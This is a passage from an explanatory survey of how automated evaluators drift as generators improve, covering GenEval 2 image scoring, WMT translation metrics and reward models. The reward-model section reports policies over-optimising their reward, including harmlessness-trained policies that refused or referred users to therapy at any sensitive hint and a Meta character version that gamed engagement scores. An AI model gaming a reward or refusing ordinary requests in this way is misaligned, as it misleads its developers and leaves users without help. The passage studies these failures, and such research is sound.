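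The arithmetic mean estimates the share of atoms that are right. The geometric mean is meant to estimate whether the whole picture is right, since a single very low probability pulls it down sharply. In the bicycle example, FLUX.1-dev got both counts wrong. The two counts had probabilities below one in ten million and the other five atoms had probabilities of 0.99, so the arithmetic mean was 0.71 and the geometric mean was 0.01.

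The geometric mean penalises an error less when the model assigns the error a lower probability. If nine atoms score 1 and the tenth scores 0.01, the picture has failed, but its geometric mean is still 0.63. This helps explain why Soft-TIFA scored all eight generators too high in Kamath and colleagues' study. It gave Gemini 44.6% where people gave it 31.0%, and Stable Diffusion 2.1 5.2% where people gave it 2.5%. The largest error was again on the strongest generator, but this time the score was too high.

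Soft-TIFA is better at telling correct pictures from wrong ones than VQAScore, which asks the model a single question about the whole prompt. Soft-TIFA's geometric mean reached an AUROC (another name for the AUC used for detectors) of 94.5%, compared with 92.4% for VQAScore. This advantage depends on the model that answers the questions. With GPT-4o, VQAScore was slightly ahead, at 91.2% to 90.6%. In an outside comparison, Marjit and colleagues used human ratings of pictures generated from the original GenEval prompts. The rank correlation with those ratings was 0.60 for GenEval 2's method, 0.51 for VQAScore and 0.48 for GenEval itself.

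### Will Soft-TIFA drift less?

Kamath and colleagues argue that Soft-TIFA should age better than VQAScore, because a simple question about one atom may be easier to answer when the kind of picture is unfamiliar. To test this, they ran both methods with three Qwen models: Qwen2-VL (August 2024), Qwen2.5-VL (January 2025) and Qwen3-VL (September 2025). With VQAScore, each model did well on generators older than itself and progressively worse on newer ones. With Soft-TIFA, performance dropped less. Replacing Qwen3-VL with Qwen2-VL lowered VQAScore's overall AUROC by 5.4 points and Soft-TIFA's by 1.5.

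The design is good because it tests an evaluator on generators that came after it, but the evidence is limited. All eight generators are older than Qwen3-VL, the model the researchers recommend, so that version had not yet been tested on a newer generator. Newer generators were also mostly better, so their remaining mistakes may be harder to spot, and the test cannot separate this effect from that of unfamiliar pictures. The figures for the oldest generators are noisy; for example, people judged only about ten of Stable Diffusion 2.1's pictures fully correct.

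Soft-TIFA also has the weaknesses of the model that answers its questions. For verbs such as "chasing", it gave the four strongest generators an average of 31.4%, while people gave them 65.0%. Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that Soft-TIFA may drift like VQAScore over a longer period, and they call for continual audits.

### GenEval 2 scores in 2026

Newer generators have not saturated GenEval 2. Mun and colleagues report geometric-mean scores of 42.1% for FLUX.2-dev and 34.2% for the smaller FLUX.2-Klein-9B, with one image per prompt. Qwen-Image-2512 scored 31.3% on a subset of 240 prompts. At least some of these tests used a larger Qwen3-VL judge than Kamath and colleagues did, so the scores may not be comparable with theirs.

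Mun and colleagues' own system raised FLUX.2-Klein-9B's score from 34.2% to 71.5%, using up to 32 rounds of drawing or editing per prompt. Much of the gain came from counting, where accuracy rose from 57.6% to 85.0%. The evidence from other prompts is much weaker. On the 600 prompts in *UniGenBench++* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025), accuracy rose only from 81.1% to 83.3%, which was not statistically significant. On DrawBench prompts, people judged that the system's pictures matched the prompt better than FLUX.2-Klein-9B's first attempts 54% of the time, counting ties as half, which was also not significant.

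The system may really be much better at the kind of prompt in GenEval 2, which lists objects to count and place. Or its pictures may suit Soft-TIFA's questions better than they suit people, since the system, like Soft-TIFA, works through a checklist of atoms. The human study cannot settle this because it did not include GenEval 2's prompts.

Prompt rewriting can also matter more than the choice of generator. Under the strict marking scheme on the harder test in *GenOlympiad* (2026), Google's Nano Banana Pro scored 23.9 and OpenAI's GPT-Image-2.5 scored 14.9. When GPT-5.6 Sol rewrote the prompts, GPT-Image-2.5's score rose to 33.0.

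Some researchers now check GenEval 2 results with a second judge. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) reports scores from Qwen3-VL-8B and from a second model, InternVL3.5-38B, which answers the same questions. If a generator's pictures score well only because of a quirk in one model, the two scores should diverge. Mistakes that both models make would still go unnoticed without human ratings.

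## Translation metrics from BLEU to LLM raters

Machine translation has the longest record of automated evaluators grading systems that keep improving. Every year WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation, holds a contest in which teams translate the same new texts and people rate the results. It holds a second contest for the evaluators, which researchers call metrics. Developers submit their metrics' scores for the translations before the human ratings come out, and the organisers then compare the scores with those ratings.

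The translation systems change every year and tend to improve, so each round tests the metrics on systems newer than the metrics' training data. Researchers also reuse some metrics unchanged as baselines, which shows how accurately a fixed evaluator scores newer systems. Comparisons between years are rough, though, because the languages, texts and rating methods change too.

### How the metrics produce a score

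BLEU, which Papineni and colleagues introduced in 2002, compares a translation with a reference, usually a translation of the same text by a person. It counts the word sequences that the two share. If pₙ is the share of the translation's n-word sequences that also appear in the reference, then

BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

where BP is a penalty for translations shorter than the reference. Suppose the reference is "the bank increased rates" and the translation is "the bank raised rates". Three of the four words match, but only one of the three word pairs does, and no longer sequence. BLEU would give this good translation zero, which is one reason researchers usually compute it over a whole test set. A later metric, chrF, compares sequences of up to six characters, so a word with the wrong ending still earns partial credit. It combines precision P, the share of the translation's sequences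 found in the reference, with recall R, the share of the reference's sequences found in the translation, as 5PR / (4P + R). Neither metric learns anything from human ratings.

Trained metrics learn from human ratings of translations. COMET22 uses a language model to turn the source text, the translation and the reference into lists of numbers, and a further network turns these into a score. Its developers trained it mainly on ratings from the WMT contests of 2017 to 2019. BLEURT works similarly but uses only the reference and the translation. MetricX-25 starts from Gemma 3 12B, a much larger language model, and was trained on ratings collected between 2015 and 2023. Trained metrics can learn that "raised" and "increased" can mean the same thing, but all the ratings used to train them are of translations by older systems.

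An LLM rater is an LLM judge prompted to grade a translation, often from 0 to 100. It needs no training on translation ratings, and many LLM raters work without a reference translation. One LLM rater, GEMBA-v2, uses GPT-4.1 mini. Some are prompted to list errors before grading, as human annotators do.

The human standard has also changed. From 2021, the metrics contest relied mostly on MQM (Multidimensional Quality Metrics), in which annotators mark each error and a formula subtracts one point for a minor error and usually five for a major one. In 2025, it used ESA (Error Span Annotation) for most language pairs, in which annotators still mark the errors but then choose an overall score between 0 ("broken") and 100 ("perfect").

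### Early tests with better translations

In *BLEURT*, Sellam, Das and Parikh (2020) tested how well a trained metric grades translations that are better than the ones it learned from, a problem they called "quality drift". They took rated translations from the 2017 contest and kept mostly low-rated ones for training and mostly high-rated ones for testing. A skew setting of up to 3 controlled how far apart the two sets were in quality.

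As the test translations got better, every metric agreed less with human ratings, including metrics that were not trained on ratings. Skewing the training data further weakened a basic version of BLEURT. At a skew of 1.0, it did worse than BERTScore, which matches words by similarity of meaning and is not trained on ratings. From 1.5, it did worse than BLEU applied to single sentences. The skew affected the full version much less. That version was first trained on 6.5 million artificial sentence pairs, made by altering sentences from Wikipedia, and it fell behind the simpler metrics only at a skew of 3.0.

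Broad preliminary training seemed to protect a metric against moderate drift. The experiment probably overstates the harm from drift in one respect, because the training set shrank as the skew rose. At the highest skew, BLEURT had only 11.9% of the original 5,344 training examples, which may explain some of its decline. But the experiment was also too easy, because the good translations in the test came from the same 2017 systems as the bad ones. A stronger system may make mistakes that none of those systems made.

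Ma, Wei and colleagues (2019) had found a similar problem with whole systems in *Results of the WMT19 Metrics Shared Task*. Across all the systems for a language pair, most metrics correlated well with human ratings. The correlation dropped as they removed the weakest systems, and among the best few it was sometimes near zero or negative. This suggested that metrics were failing on the systems developers most wanted to compare.

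Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020), in *Tangled up in BLEU*, showed that this reading went too far. A correlation over four systems is very unstable, whatever their quality, so the low figures for the top systems were too noisy to prove that metrics are especially weak at ranking them. When they moved a window of four or eight neighbouring systems down the ranking, they found low and negative correlations among weaker systems too. They also showed that one or two terrible systems, which any metric can identify, can greatly raise the overall correlation, so the high figures for all systems had been inflated. The 2019 finding still shows that systems of similar quality are generally hard to tell apart.

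### Trained metrics from 2022 to 2024

Trained metrics did very well over the next few years. In the 2022 contest, the organisers gave each metric an average rank across their comparisons with human ratings. MetricX XXL came first with 1.20, followed by COMET-22 with 1.32, while BLEURT-20 had 1.91. The best metric not trained on ratings, YiSi-1, had 3.27, and chrF had 4.70. The organisers advised researchers to stop using BLEU. Neural metrics again did better in the 2023 contest than metrics that match strings of characters or words.

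By 2024 many of the best translation systems were general-purpose LLMs, and the organisers made them the focus of that year's contest. The organisers concluded that trained metrics still performed well on LLM translations. There had been good reason to fear that the metrics would fail, because they were trained on ratings of translations by older systems, and LLMs often translate more freely than those systems did.

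This is good evidence that a trained metric can stay valid when the type of generator changes. It is stronger than a held-out-generator test because the systems being graded were actually newer and in many cases better. However, it covers only three language pairs (English to German, English to Spanish and Japanese to Chinese), all with plentiful training data.

In *Can Automatic Metrics Assess High-Quality Translations?*, Agrawal, Farinhas and colleagues (2024) pointed out that a metric can have a high overall correlation with human ratings because it separates easy sentences from hard ones, since easy sentences usually have better translations. A user choosing between translations needs to know which translation of the same sentence is better. On English to German, the correlation for XCOMET-XL, a trained metric, fell from 0.461 to 0.250 when they compared only good translations of the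 same source, and the correlations for other metrics fell too.

### Restricted range

A drop like this does not necessarily mean that a metric makes larger errors on good translations. Correlation depends on how much the translations differ in quality as well as on the metric's errors. Suppose that a metric's score is the true quality plus a random error. If σ_q is the standard deviation of quality, and σ_e is that of the error, the correlation between score and quality is

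r = σ_q / √(σ_q² + σ_e²)

If translation quality and the metric's errors both have standard deviations of 10 points, the correlation (r) between the metric and true quality is 0.71. If we keep only the good translations, and their quality has a standard deviation of just 4 points, r falls to 0.37, even though the metric's errors are the same size. Statisticians call this restriction of range. Noise in the human ratings makes it worse. If the ratings have a random error of 5 points, the same narrowing lowers the correlation between metric and ratings from 0.63 to 0.23.

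The cause of the errors matters little when choosing between two good translations of one sentence, because the metric will often pick the wrong one either way. It matters more when comparing two systems. Random errors tend to cancel over many sentences, so a longer test can fix the problem. But if the metric systematically underrates one system's style, a longer test will make the wrong answer look more certain without correcting it.

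Researchers can help tell these cases apart by having a second person rate the same translations. If the two people also agree much less on the good translations, then restricted range probably explains most of the drop. If their agreement with each other holds steady but the metric's agreement with them falls, the metric has a problem with good translations in particular. For a metric that scores on the same scale as people, researchers can also check whether its average error is larger on good translations.

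### The 2025 reversal

In 2025 the trained metrics lost their lead. Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems*, compared 48 metrics on 16 language pairs, with around 20 translation systems for each pair. They measured system-level agreement by "soft pairwise accuracy", which takes account of how certain each comparison is. For every pair of systems, a significance test on the human ratings gives one p-value and a test on the metric's scores gives another. The measure is the average over all pairs of

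1 − |p_human − p_metric|

A metric scores 1 if it supports every conclusion as strongly as the human ratings do, and about 0.5 if it contains no information about the translations.

At the item level, Lavie and colleagues took pairs of translations of the same text and counted how often the metric and the annotator agreed on which was better or that the two were tied. The table gives averages for the 14 language pairs that had references.

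| Metric | How it works | System level | Item level |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | LLM rater, no reference | 0.849 | 0.489 |
| Claude 4 | LLM rater, no reference | 0.833 | 0.352 |
| GEMBA-v2 | LLM rater, no reference | 0.811 | 0.533 |
| YiSi-1 | Similarity to reference | 0.791 | 0.558 |
| chrF | Characters shared with reference | 0.789 | 0.554 |
| BLEU | Words shared with reference | 0.770 | 0.543 |
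| MetricX-25-Ref | Trained, with reference | 0.727 | 0.539 |
| COMET22 | Trained, with reference | 0.709 | 0.539 |
| Sentinel-cand | Trained, sees only the translation | 0.572 | 0.494 |
| COMETKiwi22 | Trained, no reference | 0.526 | 0.484 |
| Sentinel-src | Trained, sees only the source text | 0.509 | 0.193 |

At system level, chrF beat COMET22 by 0.080, and even BLEU did better than COMET22. COMETKiwi22, one of the best reference-free metrics in 2022, did worse still. It ranked systems barely better than Sentinel-src, which doesn't use the translations. The organisers include the two Sentinel metrics as a check, since a high score for either would mean that the test was too easy or contained unintended clues. A developer who still relied on COMETKiwi22 because of its 2022 results would have learned almost nothing from its ranking of the 2025 systems.

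GPT-4.1 was the best at ranking systems but mediocre at judging single translations, where it did slightly worse than Sentinel-cand, a metric that scores translations without using the source text. The other 11 models that the organisers prompted in the same way scored lower there, though some LLM raters entered by contestants, including GEMBA-v2, did better.

Ties may explain part of this. Sentinel-src gives every translation of a text the same score, so it always predicts a tie. Its item-level score of 0.193 must therefore be about the share of pairs that annotators scored equally. A metric that never predicted a tie and ordered pairs at random would get half of the other pairs right, for a score of about 0.40. Claude 4 scored lower than that, though it ranked systems very well, most likely because it gave many translations the same round number, such as 85. Each such tie counted as an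 error unless the annotator had also scored the two translations equally. The scoring method lets a metric treat small differences as ties, but it cannot separate translations that the metric scored identically. Coarse scores can still show which system is better when they are averaged over hundreds of texts.

People also struggled to judge single translations consistently. Alon Lavie told Slator that even human evaluators miss different errors in such difficult texts. Some of the item-level disagreement must therefore come from the annotators.

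Even a metric that ranks systems well may be wrong about a small lead. Lavie and colleagues calculated how large a difference in score must be for an 80% chance that the human ratings also show a significant difference. They did the same for significance in the metric's own scores.

| Metric | Difference usually significant in the metric's own scores | Difference usually significant in human ratings |
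|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.87 | 3.0 |
| chrF | 0.66 | 2.8 |
| COMET22 | 0.0041 | 0.017 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.5 | 6.1 |

For all four metrics, the second threshold is about three to four times the first. A developer can therefore find a statistically significant gain in COMET22 that is far too small to predict what people would think. The significance test shows only that the score would probably rise again on similar texts.

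### Possible reasons for the reversal

Lavie and colleagues called the older metrics' strong results surprising. They first checked whether their scoring method was the cause by switching to ordinary pairwise accuracy, which WMT had used from 2021 to 2023. This measures how often a metric and people put two systems in the same order. With it, chrF scored 0.783 and COMET22 0.701, almost the same as before, so the newer scoring method did not cause the reversal.

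The organisers then listed differences between the 2025 test and earlier ones. They had deliberately chosen texts that were hard to translate. The texts were also longer, about a paragraph each, so there were fewer to score. Several languages, including Bhojpuri and Maasai, were new to WMT, and translation quality varied more widely than before. Each of these differences could hurt a metric trained on single sentences in well-resourced languages. The organisers did not test them separately and called for more analysis.

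Two other choices may have affected the ranking. To save effort, the organisers had people rate only the half of the texts whose translations differed most between systems, as measured by chrF. This may have favoured chrF and similar metrics by selecting texts on which their scores varied a lot. The organisers also used automatic metrics when choosing which translation systems to include. Scores on those metrics vary less among the chosen systems, which tends to lower the metrics' correlation with human ratings. The size of each effect is unknown, but neither could easily explain COMETKiwi22's collapse on its own.

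Lavie gave Slator a simpler explanation, that metrics built on data from an earlier era, COMET in particular, had absorbed its biases. This fits COMET22, since most of its training ratings were at least six years old. It fits MetricX-25 less well. That metric's training ratings ran to 2023 and its underlying language model was new, yet the version with references beat COMET22 by only 0.018. Newer data may have helped a little, but it did not restore the lead that trained metrics had in 2022.

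### Translation systems tuned to the metrics

Another explanation is that developers had tuned some translation systems to the metrics, either by training a system to raise its COMET score or by using a metric to choose among its candidate translations. In quality-estimation re-ranking, a reference-free metric picks the translation it scores highest. In minimum Bayes risk decoding, each candidate translation y is compared with all the other candidates y′, as if each were a reference, and the winner is the one with the highest total

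Σ M(y, y′)

where M is the metric. The candidate most like the others wins, as the metric measures likeness. Both methods can really improve translations, but they also favour translations that the metric overrates.

Before the human ratings came out, the organisers of the translation contest warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) that the automatic ranking might favour systems that used either kind of re-ranking. They said the human ranking would replace it.

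Lavie and colleagues tested how much tuning translation systems to metrics affected system-level agreement. They recalculated agreement using only systems that were very unlikely to have been tuned this way, mainly general-purpose LLMs and public translation services.

| Metric | All systems | Systems unlikely to be tuned | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.849 | 0.840 | −0.009 |
| chrF | 0.789 | 0.786 | −0.003 |
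| BLEU | 0.770 | 0.769 | −0.001 |
| MetricX-25-Ref | 0.727 | 0.749 | +0.022 |
| COMET22 | 0.709 | 0.770 | +0.060 |
| Sentinel-cand | 0.572 | 0.684 | +0.112 |
| COMETKiwi22 | 0.526 | 0.551 | +0.025 |

COMET22 improved by 0.060, while chrF hardly changed. The gap between them shrank from 0.080 to 0.016, so tuned systems could account for most of COMET22's deficit against chrF. COMET22's gap to GPT-4.1 only halved, from 0.140 to 0.070. COMETKiwi22 was still close to useless, so tuning explains little of its poor performance.

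The test does not isolate the effect of tuning, because small specialised translators are more likely to be among the excluded systems. But if the remaining systems were simply easier to rank, chrF, BLEU and GPT-4.1 should have improved too, and they did not.

Sentinel-cand gained the most, even though developers have little reason to tune a system to a metric that cannot measure accuracy. The tuned systems had probably learned a style that trained metrics in general score highly, because those metrics were trained on many of the same ratings. If so, a developer who tunes a system to one trained metric cannot get an independent check from another. Lavie and colleagues warn developers only against evaluating a system with a metric used to train it, but the Sentinel-cand result suggests also avoiding metrics trained on many of the same ratings.

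This is a case of over-optimisation, which researchers have studied most closely in reward models. A held-out-generator test in 2022 would not have predicted it, because few translation systems had then been built to score well on COMET. Developers began optimising for COMET later, because it had been successful as a metric.

### References that are worse than the translations

chrF's good year may also be hard to repeat, because chrF depends on the quality of the reference. As long as human translators are clearly better than machines, a translation closer to the human one is usually better. Once machines catch up, a better translation may score lower simply because it differs from a mediocre reference.

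In 2025, annotators already rated some machine translations above the human reference in some languages. They rated the references along with the machine translations instead of assuming the references were correct. In five language pairs the reference ranked first alone. But it placed between 9th and 11th of 19 from English to Russian, between 11th and 13th of 19 from English to Chinese, and between 9th and 12th of 21 from Czech to German. Professional translators had written these references from scratch.

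Lavie and colleagues compared each metric's system-level agreement in the three language pairs with poor references and the five with excellent ones. With poor references, agreement was lower by 0.152 for chrF, 0.151 for BLEU and 0.163 for YiSi-1. It was lower by only 0.043 for COMET22, which also uses the source text, and by 0.030 for GPT-4.1, which uses no reference.

Several smaller LLM raters did much better in the pairs with poor references, with Command R7B gaining 0.201. The organisers had expected reference-free metrics to do relatively well there, but a rater that isn't given the reference can't benefit from a bad one, so something else must also differ between the two groups. Language is an obvious candidate, because the pairs with poor references are translations into Russian, Chinese and German, which small models handle far better than Icelandic or Estonian. With only eight language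 pairs, it is hard to separate the two effects. The losses for chrF, BLEU and YiSi-1 still suggest that poor references hurt these metrics, because language seems to have helped the smaller LLM raters in the same pairs.

These results suggest that the two older kinds of metric lose validity for different reasons. Trained metrics become less reliable when systems are tuned to them. Developers have less reason to tune systems to string metrics, but those metrics lose their basis when systems translate better than the references. An average over 14 language pairs hides this second problem, because many of those pairs still had references better than any machine translation.

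### New kinds of mistake

Stronger translation systems also made mistakes that earlier systems seldom made. In 2025, some replied in the wrong language, dialect or script. When asked for Egyptian Arabic, they often wrote Modern Standard Arabic. Some used Latin letters when asked for Serbian in Cyrillic script, and some produced a mixture of languages when asked for Bhojpuri. Such a translation could be fluent and accurate but useless to the person who requested it. The automatic metrics that helped to choose systems for human evaluation did not detect these errors.

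Lavie and colleagues tested whether metrics could detect "catastrophic" translations, which they defined as those an annotator scored below 10 out of 100. They used the cut-off that worked best for each metric on the test data, so the results are the best each could achieve. The table shows F1 in percent.

| Rater | Egyptian Arabic | Bhojpuri | Serbian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second human annotator | 98 | 78 | 86 |
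| GPT-4.1 | 84 | 39 | 74 |
| Claude 4 | 77 | 61 | 73 |
| GEMBA-v2 | 76 | 25 | 29 |
| COMET22 | 79 | 30 | 42 |
| Sentinel-src | 76 | 18 | 8 |

The Arabic scores are less impressive than they look, because Sentinel-src, which is not given the translations, reached 76%. It presumably did so by calling every translation catastrophic, which scores well when about three in five are. COMET22 scored only three points higher. People identified the catastrophic translations almost perfectly, so the task was not inherently hard.

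LLM raters were not reliably better here. GPT-4.1 did well on Serbian, but GEMBA-v2, which uses a smaller model from the same family, caught far fewer of the failures despite ranking systems well overall. The two raters differ in both prompt and model size, so it is unclear which mattered. A metric could hardly have learned about these mistakes from older systems' translations, and a test on other systems of the same period would not have included them.

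### The 2026 contest

The organisers presented the 2026 results in Budapest at the end of October. The programme in Machine Translate's *WMT26* lists the metrics contest paper, whose title gives its main finding: "Compact Open Models are Competitive Quality Evaluators". If these models include small LLM raters, that would be a marked change from 2025, when Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.663 at system level and Mistral 7B only 0.527. The title may instead refer to small models trained on ratings. Either way, it doesn't show whether chrF beat COMET again, so that reversal is established only for 2025.

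The two years would be difficult to compare directly anyway, because WMT26 (2026) covered 21 language pairs, 11 of them new, and its references were no longer written from scratch. The organisers either corrected machine translations or generated references automatically and selected among them. This may remove the weakest references, but it could also raise the string-metric scores of whichever system supplied the draft, since the reference will share much of that system's wording.

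The human standard changed too, to a contrastive version of ESA in which annotators judge several translations at once. In *Pterodactyl*, Garland and Berger (2026) describe preparing an LLM rater for a standard they had not seen. One of the contest's new tasks required a cut-off score to decide whether a translation was free of errors. Because the new annotators might be stricter or more lenient, they looked for a prompt that agreed well with the 2025 ratings over a wide range of cut-offs, even if another prompt agreed slightly better at its best cut-off. They tested on only two language pairs, English to Chinese and English to German, and an artificial set for Northern Sámi, and called extrapolating from these a "cardinal sin".

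LLM raters may also soon lose an advantage they had in 2025. GPT-4.1's agreement with people barely changed when the organisers removed the tuned systems, presumably because few developers had tuned a system to an LLM rater. Some developers now use LLM raters to choose translations. *UvA-MT's Participation in the WMT26 General Translation Shared Task* (2026) describes a system that produces several translations in turn and has an LLM compare them in pairs for accuracy and how well they follow the instructions. For a given budget, this gave better quality than producing the candidates independently or revising a translation without a judge. If the practice spreads, LLM raters will increasingly grade translations that similar raters have already picked.

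## Reward models and the policies trained on them

Only some developers tuned their translation systems to COMET, but the main purpose of a reward model is to tune another model. Researchers call the model being trained the policy. The policy is the generator here, and each round of training changes the answers that the reward model has to grade.

Some large developers now replace their reward models regularly. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes the models behind Meta's AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Meta released eight versions between August 2024 and April 2025 and kept retraining its reward models on recent conversations. Other researchers have started to update the reward model during a single training run. Both practices rest on the belief that a reward model that scored the old policy's outputs accurately may not do so for the new policy's.

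### From pairs of answers to a score

A reward model usually starts as a language model. Developers swap the part that predicts the next word for one that outputs a single number, the reward. They then train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, in which a person has picked the better answer. The Bradley-Terry model, an old formula for turning comparisons into scores, links the rewards to people's choices. If r(x, A) is the reward for answer A to prompt x, the probability that a person prefers A to B is

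P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(x, B) − r(x, A)))

Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Training adjusts the model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible, by minimising the average of

loss = −log P(chosen beats rejected) = log(1 + exp(r(x, rejected) − r(x, chosen)))

The loss on a pair is 0.13 if the chosen answer's reward is two points higher than the rejected answer's, and 2.13 if it is two points lower. Only the difference matters, so adding ten points to every reward would not change the loss. EORM's loss has the same form, except that a good solution has low energy instead of high reward.

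Developers can use the rewards in two main ways. In best-of-n sampling, the policy writes n answers and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. In reinforcement learning, the policy writes answers, and an algorithm such as PPO (proximal policy optimisation) adjusts it so that high-reward answers become more likely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, is the usual name for the whole process. Developers often subtract a penalty for straying from the starting policy, so that the policy trains on

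r(x, y) − λ × KL

where y is its answer and λ sets the size of the penalty. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities for different answers have moved from where they began. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on an earlier family of chatbots, gives one reason for the penalty: without it, a policy can earn high rewards for answers that people rate poorly.

### Accuracy on newer conversations

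Nie and colleagues kept four reward models from the autumn of 2024, each trained on all the labelled conversations up to a certain date. They tested each on four batches of comparisons, in which annotators had read an existing conversation and picked the more engaging of two replies. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which the reward model and the annotator agreed.

| Training data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
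|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 September | 72.5 | 57.2 | 55.8 | 57.5 |
| 18 October | 71.5 | 72.1 | 55.7 | 55.5 |
| 18 November | 73.2 | 74.3 | 72.5 | 61.9 |
| 29 December | 74.2 | 73.5 | 75.4 | 74.2 |

The first reward model, from September, was 72.5% accurate on that month's conversations but 57.2% accurate on the October batch, not far above chance. Results were worse when annotators chatted with the characters themselves and rated the replies as they went. In that setting, the model agreed with the annotators on 60.8% of the September pairs and 50.0% to 51.3% of the later ones.

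Almost all of the September model's loss came with the next batch, and it did no worse in December than in October. A decline caused by each new policy moving a little further from the training data would have been more gradual. Other things changed along with the policy. Meta's annotation questions evolved during the project, the characters gained the ability to draw pictures, and the users may have changed too. Nie and colleagues say they kept the annotation guidelines as consistent as they could. Still, the figures show only how fast a reward model went out of date in one product, not how much of that was due to the policy.

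### Unfamiliar pairs and harder pairs

The older reward models apparently failed on the newer pairs because those pairs were unfamiliar, and retraining fixed that. The December reward model (bottom row of the table) was right 74.2% of the time on both the September and December batches. If the newer pairs had been inherently harder to judge, it should have done worse on them.

An earlier study found the opposite pattern. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic trained an early assistant, using comparisons of answers from three sources: a basic model, the same model with a reward model choosing its best answers (usually from 16), and policies trained by reinforcement learning. The quality of the answers rose from each source to the next, but the final reward model's accuracy fell from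 74% to 70% to 67%. It had been trained on comparisons from all three sources, so unfamiliarity is a poor explanation for the fall, though it had seen fewer comparisons of the best answers than of the others.

Bai and colleagues also found that accuracy was lower on pairs in which both answers had high rewards. They gave three possible reasons: telling two sophisticated answers apart may take more ability, the training data had few excellent answers, and two excellent answers tend to be close in quality. The last reason is the same restriction of range that affects translation metrics.

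*Llama 2* shows how much a reward model's accuracy depends on how close two answers are in quality. Annotators picked the better of two answers and said how much better it was. The table gives the percentage accuracy of Meta's two reward models, each on its own kind of data.

| How much better the chosen answer was | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7 | 94.3 |
| Better | 67.5 | 76.3 |
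| Slightly better | 60.9 | 65.7 |
| Negligibly better, or unsure | 54.7 | 55.3 |

With equal numbers of the four kinds of pair, the helpfulness model would be right 66% of the time. Suppose a better policy writes answers that are more alike, so that the shares become 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, from the most clearly different pairs to the closest. Overall accuracy would fall to 62%, even though the reward model's accuracy on each kind of pair had not changed. People also agreed with each other less on the close pairs. Meta argued that accuracy on the clearly different pairs matters most for improving the policy. If so, a drop like this would do little harm.

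Meta instead collected new comparisons every week, over a million in total, and gathered some from the latest policies before each new round of training. *Llama 2* justifies this by stating that a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" on a new policy's answers, citing earlier research. Nie and colleagues' table is better evidence for the claim because it tracks individual reward models over time.

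### When the reward rises and quality does not

So far the reward model has only been grading the policy. Training the policy against it adds the risk of over-optimisation.

Bai and colleagues ran into this while training for harmlessness. Some of their policies gave the same exaggerated reply to anything remotely sensitive, such as telling users to seek therapy at the least sign of distress. Refusals and referrals easily earned a high harmlessness reward, so the policies learned to give them whether or not they were useful.

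To find out when over-optimisation starts, Bai and colleagues split their comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They trained a policy against one of them and used the other only to check the results. The two gave very similar scores until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave the policy higher scores than the other did. The gap was smaller when the reward models were larger.

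The method needs no new human labels, but it misses any mistake that both reward models make. This is a serious gap because both learned from the same annotators' judgments of the same models' answers. Meta used a similar check for *Llama 2*, with a second reward model trained on broader public data, and found no divergence.

Bai and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to compare snapshots of the policy. The policy improved, but by much less than the reward model's scores predicted. A good part of the gap arose because the policy wrote only the final reply in each training conversation, after other models had written the rest, while the crowdworkers talked to it from the start. A reward model's scores can therefore be misleading even when the policy isn't exploiting its mistakes, if the scored conversations differ from the ones people have with the policy.

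More recently, Nie and colleagues counted how often a reward model scored replies from each new version of Meta's characters above the previous version's. On prompts from users, successful versions had usually won 50% to 65% of these comparisons. Version 12 won 70.7% on those prompts, but only 43.7% on prompts from internal testing. In a week-long trial of version 12, a measure of how deeply users engaged fell by 2.9%, whereas version 11 had raised it by 18.2%. Emoji use had also spiked.

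Nie and colleagues now treat a very high win rate as a warning. They aim for 60% and try to stay below 65%. The next three versions kept to this limit and engagement rose again, which is encouraging, but a limit based on one failure among eight releases is a rough one. (Engagement was what Meta wanted to increase. Whether more of it was good for the users is a separate question.)

### How far a policy can go before quality falls

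Tracking over-optimisation closely would require human ratings at many points in training, which is expensive. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a model in place of people. They treated the scores of a six-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the "gold" reward model, as the truth. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these to train smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they optimised a policy against a small reward model and tracked how the gold score changed.

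One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. When the small reward model chose from 10 answers, it picked the correct one, "A sponge". When it chose from 100, it picked an answer about a tornado. Its own score rose from 0.23 to 0.90, while the gold score fell from 0.48 to −0.34. The gold model was also imperfect. When the small model chose from 30,000 answers, it picked one about potholes, which the gold model scored at 0.55, higher than the sponge.

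Averaged over many prompts, the gold score followed a smooth curve. Gao and colleagues measured how far the policy had moved by d, the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n sampling, the divergence depends only on n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

where log is the natural logarithm. With the starting policy's score set to 0, the gold score R was close to

R(d) = d(α − βd) for best-of-n

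R(d) = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning

Here α describes how much the policy gains at first, and β how quickly the reward model's mistakes eat into the gains. The two methods have their own values of both. (The second formula can't be right very near the start, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.)

The peak comes where the slope of the curve is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so

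d at the peak = α / (2β), and R at the peak = α² / (4β)

For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β log d − β, so

d at the peak = exp(α/β − 1), and R at the peak = β × exp(α/β − 1)

In an invented example of best-of-n with α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which means a KL of 4 and about 147 answers per prompt.

| Answers per prompt (n) | Distance (d) | True score (R) |
|---|---|---|
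| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 22,000 | 3.00 | 0.75 |

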